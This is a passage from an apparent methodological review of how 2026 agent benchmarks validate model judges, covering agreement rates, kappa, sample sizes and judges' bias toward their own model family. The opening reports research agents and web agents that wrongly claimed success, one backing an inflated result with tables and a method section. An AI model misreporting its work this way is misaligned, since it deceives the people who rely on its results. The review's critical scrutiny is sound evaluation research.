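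A judge that took the reported numbers at face value would probably have scored the work far too high, because it appeared to describe a new technique in detail and show a measured improvement. Web agents that wrongly claim success pose the same risk, but here the claim came with tables and a method section. Owen and Bye conclude that a person has to check each of the agent's results carefully, which reduces the benefit of using the agent.

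A model judge with access to the transcripts and all the training logs could do some of that checking, perhaps just by counting the runs. Rerunning the code on a fresh machine, as PaperBench does, would also help if the training is repeated with new random settings rather than the lucky result being reloaded. Neither measure would show whether the agent had chosen suitable experiments and data, which was one of the experts' main objections in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

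### METR's hard-to-score tasks

METR's November 2026 update on how well models can do AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds open-ended work to the software tasks with checkable answers on which METR bases its time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's account of two such tasks.

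In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. These researchers build evaluations for a living, so they know what a useful one looks like. But the score of zero would be easier to interpret if they had also scored designs by humans. METR's study of code maintainers did include a human baseline of this kind.

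In the other task, models were the graders: they scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. The tools that helped the agent judge on DevAI would be of little use here, because there are no files to open or programs to run. To show that a newer model matches human performance, researchers would need people to grade the same arguments without seeing the model's scores, and enough of them to tell a mistaken grade from a reasonable difference of opinion.

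## What agent papers of 2026 report when they validate a model judge

Many papers that grade agents with a model judge have people check a sample of its verdicts, and describe the check in a short appendix. In the main text, they usually report an agreement rate and a kappa, then call the judge reliable. How well the check supports that claim depends on details such as how many successful runs the sample contained.

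Five papers from 2026 show how much these checks vary. They are a small selection, so they can't show how common each practice is.

- Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, test assistants that receive photos and screenshots and act on them in simulated apps. Claude 4.5 Sonnet decides whether each run succeeded.
- Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, test phone agents on vague requests, such as booking "my usual restaurant". Claude Sonnet 5 checks each run against about five requirements.
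- *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) tests agents that collect several facts from different web pages. GPT-4.1 mini compares the final answer with a reference answer.
- Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, turn the success criteria of existing benchmarks into subgoals written in plain language, and GPT-4.1 judges each one.
- Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, leave success to tests. GPT-5.5 labels what each step of a run was for and where failed repairs went wrong.

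| Paper | Sample | Annotators | Blind to the judge? | Each run labelled more than once? | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 100 runs | 3 | Yes | Yes, by all three | 86% | 0.71 |
| Ning and colleagues | 100 runs | 2 | Not stated | No | 97.0% per task, 95.7% per requirement | 0.94, 0.89 |
| *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* | 50 final answers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 96% | 0.83 |
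| Chong and colleagues | 79 runs, 274 subgoals | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not given | 0.60 to 0.94 |
| Fan and colleagues | 200 runs, 15,610 labels | 3 | Not stated | No | About 94% | 0.93 |

The lowest raw agreement in the table, 86%, comes from the most careful check. Ma and colleagues' three experts labelled every run without seeing the judge's verdicts, and pairs of them agreed on 89% of runs on average, with a kappa of 0.78. The judge's 86% is therefore close to the agreement between two experts. The 97% in iPrefBench can't be compared with agreement between annotators, because its two annotators each labelled a different 50 runs.

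### What 48 out of 50 establishes

The check in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* has the smallest sample, but the paper publishes all four cells of the result.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 6 | 1 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 1 | 42 |

The judge agreed with people on 48 of 50 answers. If the 50 answers were a random sample, the 95% interval for agreement would be about 87% to 99%, so the judge could disagree with people on as many as one answer in eight. People marked 43 of the 50 answers incorrect, so a judge that marked every answer incorrect would have agreed with them 86% of the time.

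The sample is much less informative about the judge's passes, because it contains only seven. Six were right, which gives a precision of 86% with an interval from about 49% to 97%. To narrow that to within five points either way, annotators would have to check about 190 passes. At this judge's pass rate, that means labelling more than 1,300 randomly chosen answers. Sampling only from the judge's passes requires far less labelling. The ANCHOR study did this when its annotators checked 100 desktop runs that the judge had accepted.

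Whether 50 answers are enough to validate the judge depends on the claim. The paper's main finding is that its best agent returned a final answer on 96.0% of tasks but got only 33.3% fully right. No plausible error rate for this judge could account for the 63-point gap. The paper also compares agents trained on three different mixtures of data, which got 46, 47 and 50 of 150 answers right under the same limits. A judge that errs on one answer in 25 would make about six mistakes per agent, so the check cannot support a ranking of the three.

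### A judge that did worse than a constant answer

A second judge in MM-ToolSandBox checks whether the language model playing the user behaved plausibly. One annotator labelled 100 runs and found the simulated user acceptable in 90.

This judge agreed with the annotator on 77 of 100 runs, but it would have agreed on 90 if it had approved every run. It caught only four of the ten users the annotator considered faulty, and 17 of the 21 users it flagged were fine. Ma and colleagues call the 77% agreement high and attribute the low kappa, 0.14, to the rarity of failures. Rare failures do lower kappa, but they don't explain why the judge agreed with the annotator less often than it would have by approving every run.

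The paper then uses this judge to remove runs with a faulty user, and finds that the agents' ranking hardly changes. But most of the judge's flags were wrong and it missed most of the faulty users, so this filtering probably removed many sound runs and kept many bad ones. The annotator found ten faulty users in 100 runs, which is better evidence that the simulated user was usually good enough.

### A strict judge and a score below 50%

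The main judge in MM-ToolSandBox is stricter than the experts it was compared with. It passed two of the 56 runs that a majority of experts had failed, but failed 12 of the 44 that a majority had passed. Ma and colleagues chose it partly for this strictness and tell readers to treat the published scores as lower bounds.

Their abstract nevertheless presents it as a finding that even the best model succeeds less than half the time. That model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 48.8%. With a recall of 32/44 = 72.7% and a false-pass rate of 2/56 = 3.6%, the correction formula from the first section gives

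(0.488 − 0.036) / (0.727 − 0.036) = 65%.

The margin of error is about 15 points either way, mostly because the estimate of recall uses only 44 successful runs. The calculation also assumes that the judge treats Opus's runs like the average run in the sample. Even so, the agent probably completed more than half of its tasks, and the headline figure depends partly on the choice of a strict judge.

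The weakest agents' scores can't be treated as lower bounds, because with these error rates false passes outnumber false fails once the true success rate drops below about 12%. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 11.6%, close to that threshold. The interval for the false-pass rate reaches 12%, so in the worst case an agent that never succeeded could have got the same score. The 100 labelled runs came from Claude 4.5 Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and the largest Qwen model, so they include none from Qwen 3.5-4B.

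### From requirements to whole tasks

When a run has to meet several requirements, a judge's agreement with people per requirement can be much higher than its agreement per task. In iPrefBench, the judge and the annotators agreed on 95.7% of requirements. If the judge's errors are independent, it would pass a run that meets all five of its requirements only about 80% of the time (0.957⁵), because a single false fail is enough to fail the run.

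The published agreement is higher per task, at 97.0%, than per requirement. At about five requirements per run, the sample contained roughly 21 disagreements over requirements, but the final verdict differed in only three of the 100 runs. This is probably because most runs failed. The seven agents in the study succeeded on 26% to 48% of tasks, and when a run has clearly missed one requirement, a disagreement over another doesn't change the verdict. Some runs may also have contained several disagreements.

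Agreement per task should therefore drop as agents improve, even if the judge's accuracy on each requirement stays the same. On a benchmark where agents meet every requirement in nine runs out of ten, nearly every false fail would change the verdict on a task. Ning and colleagues were right to report both figures, but the 97% was measured on agents that fail most of their tasks.

The requirements in iPrefBench are also unusually easy to check. In one task the agent must pay a friend back for a concert ticket, and the judge has hidden notes that list the friend as Theo Nguyen and the amount as $85. High agreement on facts like these is weak evidence of how well the same judge would apply an airline's cancellation policy. Im's two annotators at first agreed on how to apply such a policy in only 65% of runs.

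### Thousands of labels from 200 runs

The 15,610 labels in the coding study are by far the largest sample in the table, but they come from only 200 runs, with about 78 labels per run. Labels from the same run tend to be right or wrong together. If an agent has an odd way of running its tests, the judge may misread every such step. The first section's formula for panels of judges also applies here. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same run, 78 labels carry as much information as 78 / (1 + 77 × 0.1), or about nine independent ones. The whole sample would then be equivalent to about 1,800 independent labels, which is still plenty for an average over all steps.

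The labels behind this average have a more serious imbalance. All but 50 concern the purpose of a single step, such as searching for code or running a test. The other 50 concern the point at which a failed repair first went wrong, which requires understanding the whole run. Fan and colleagues use the judge's verdicts on that question to explain thousands of failures. For instance, they report that when they took away Mistral's file tools and left it only a command line, the share of its failures caused by never finding the right file rose from 16% to 41%. On the 50 diagnoses, the judge's agreement with each annotator ranged from 87.5% to 100%, and each annotator saw only about 17. The increase for Mistral is probably too large to be judge error, but differences of a few points between other settings could be.

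The judge's rate of agreement also varied among the three annotators. On steps in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the judge agreed with one annotator 79.8% of the time and with another 97.3%. Either one annotator had harder runs or the two applied the categories differently. If all three had labelled even 20 of the same runs, comparing their labels could have distinguished these explanations.

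### The same prompt and the same evidence

Ma and colleagues gave their annotators exactly what the judge received, including its prompt, the criteria for completing the task and a list of changes to the database, so that any disagreement would reflect the judge's reasoning rather than a difference in information. This is a sound way to test whether the judge applies its instructions properly.

Agreement between a judge and human annotators can't show whether the instructions and evidence they were given are good enough. Suppose a conference changes its keynote speaker after the benchmark's builders have written the reference answer. An agent finds the new name on the website, and the judge marks it wrong. An annotator working from the same reference answer also marks it wrong, and the two verdicts count as agreement in the appendix. The check in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* has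 this weakness because the people and the judge worked from the same reference answers, although the builders had verified those answers separately.

Missing evidence causes the same problem. Chong and colleagues let their judge read the trajectory but not the database, and they acknowledge that it will miss an action that fails without leaving a sign in the trajectory. A person who reads only the trajectory will miss it too. The experts in AgentRewardBench could open the website, so their labels could reveal errors caused by what the judge had not seen. A benchmark builder could give some annotators only the judge's inputs and let others investigate freely. Comparing the two groups' labels would show how many of the judge's errors come from its limited inputs.

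MM-ToolSandBox has a partial safeguard, because experts separately reviewed all 300 candidate tasks, corrected about 50 and removed 42. But the judge was also used to test whether tasks were solvable. The team gave an agent the correct outcome in advance and required both a near-perfect database and a pass from the judge. If the judge rejected a correct solution, the task went to the experts for possible correction or removal. The judge may therefore look slightly better on the remaining tasks than it would on new ones.

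### One judge, four agents

An average over several agents can hide large differences in how well a judge grades each of them. Chong and colleagues report kappa separately for four agents on the airline tasks of τ²-bench and on ToolSandbox, a set of phone-assistant tasks. The judge was always GPT-4.1.

| Agent's model | Kappa, τ²-bench airline | Kappa, ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.94 |
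| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The judge did worst on both benchmarks when it graded an agent built on its own model. This would fit the earlier finding that models tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. But each figure is based on only 27 to 42 subgoals from nine or ten runs. If people judged three quarters of the 40 subgoals behind the kappa of 0.60 to be met, its margin of error would be about 0.3 either way, even before allowing for several subgoals coming from the same run.

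The paper omits the raw counts, so a reader can't tell whether the low values come partly from a lopsided sample, or whether the judge was too lenient or too strict with GPT-4.1. Annotators could mark a case as ambiguous, and the researchers counted all such cases as agreement with the judge, which can only raise the result.

Agreement is high for three of the four agents, though Chong and colleagues describe all these results as high agreement. Determining whether GPT-4.1 is better than GPT-4o requires a judge that is equally good at judging both, and these figures give some reason to doubt that this one is.

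### A second model as a check

Regrading every run with a second model costs far less than hiring annotators. Papers often present agreement between the two judges as evidence that the results are sound.

Agreement between judges is a poor measure of their accuracy. Two judges that are each right on 86% of runs could agree on all of them if they make the same mistakes, or on only 72% if they never err on the same run. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 76%. A higher figure may mean that the judges are more accurate or that they share more of their errors, and only human labels can distinguish the two. The errors of the nine judges in the first section overlapped heavily, and more voting among them would not have revealed this.

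Ma and colleagues had four models judge the 100 runs that their experts had labelled. The experts passed 44% of these runs.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 18% | 7% | 51% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 4% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 16% | 16% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 4% | 41% | 28% |

With 100 runs, the differences in agreement among the top three are too small to matter, but the kinds of error clearly differ. Claude and GPT-5.4 are both much too strict, although they come from different companies. If the team had used GPT-5.4 to check Claude's scores, it would have seen no sign that they were too low, because GPT-5.4 is even stricter. Qwen's verdicts would have given the team reason to ask whether the scores were too low, but it would still have needed the experts to find out.

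The team also regraded all the agents' runs with Gemini and Qwen. The three judges ranked the agents almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but their scores differed a lot. Qwen 3.5-27B's completion rate was 34.9% with Claude as the judge, 39.5% with Gemini and 47.3% with the larger Qwen model. A high rank correlation is also easy to get when the agents' scores are spread from 12% to 49%. It doesn't show which agent is better when scores are close, as they were at the top, where Claude 4.5 Opus led Gemini 3.1 Pro by two tasks out of 258.

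In iPrefBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash regraded every run and agreed with the original judge, Claude Sonnet 5, on 96.4% of task verdicts, leaving about 33 disagreements in 910 runs. Sonnet 5 was also one of the agents, and it finished four tasks ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the disagreements mostly involved these two agents, they could easily reverse the agents' order. Ning and colleagues report only the total, although a breakdown by agent would have shown whether each judge favoured its own model family.

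*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of programming tasks from Explyt, a company that sells a coding agent. The researchers took runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same tasks and had both models judge which agent had done better on each of five aspects.

The two judges picked different winners in 36 of 157 comparisons (23%). In 29 of these, each judge picked the agent from its own family, and in the other seven, each picked the agent from the other judge's family. Random errors would have split the disagreements about evenly. Eleven of the 29 were about the most subjective aspect, how pleasant the agent was to work with, and none of the seven were.

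The comparison can't show which judge was biased, or whether both were, because no person judged the same pairs. The effect was also modest, since both judges preferred GPT-5.5's work on average. But two judges with opposite biases will at least disagree, which reveals a problem. If GPT-5.5 were compared with an agent from a third company, and the second judge were another OpenAI model, the two judges could share a bias toward GPT-5.5 and agree.

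### Are people the right standard for long coding runs?

All these criticisms assume that human labels are worth having, which Podivilov and colleagues doubt for long coding runs. To grade one, a person has to read a long record of messages, commands and edits, then apply a rubric of several pages. They call this work exhausting and error-prone, and argue that human annotation is not the obvious gold standard people often assume it to be.

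Their evidence is an impression from early, informal experiments that their model judge agreed with annotators at least as often as the annotators agreed with each other. They call the experiments preliminary and small, give no numbers, and leave a formal study for later.

Better-documented studies give the argument some support. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and Wang, Pradel and Liu couldn't decide whether most of the suspicious patches they inspected were correct. But the experts in Ma and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 89% of runs, from agents that averaged between 28 and 51 steps per task. Those were not coding runs, but they were long enough to be tiring to review.

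Even if the impression is right, it doesn't make the judge a better standard. Mistakes caused by fatigue differ from person to person, so adding annotators can correct them. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Asking the same judge three times helps much less, because it mostly repeats its errors. A majority vote may not correct mistakes caused by a confusing rubric, since the rubric can mislead all three people in the same way.

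AgentLens combines the judge's scores with code that runs tests and inspects the changed files. When both models ran in Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 passed all of the code's checks on 29 of 32 runs and Opus 4.7 on 26, but the judge gave Opus's final results a higher score, 91 points to 80. The judge may have detected real defects that the code can't, or Opus may simply have presented its work better. Without human labels, somebody would have to read the runs to find out.

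The judge's written reviews could make that reading quicker, because they cite the exact places in a run that support each score. They have already helped find faults in the test set-up. Kimi K2.6 came last on the leaderboard with 28.1 points, and 20 of the 21 reviews of its tool use reported badly formatted arguments. The researchers traced this to a bug at the service that hosted the model, so the score was a poor measure of its ability to program.

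Checking a passage the judge cites takes much less work than reading a whole run, but it shows annotators the judge's reasoning, which can sway them, as it did the Universal Verifier's annotators. It would be safer for annotators to record their verdicts before seeing the judge's output and use its citations only where the verdicts disagree. A third person would then settle those cases without knowing which verdict came from the model.
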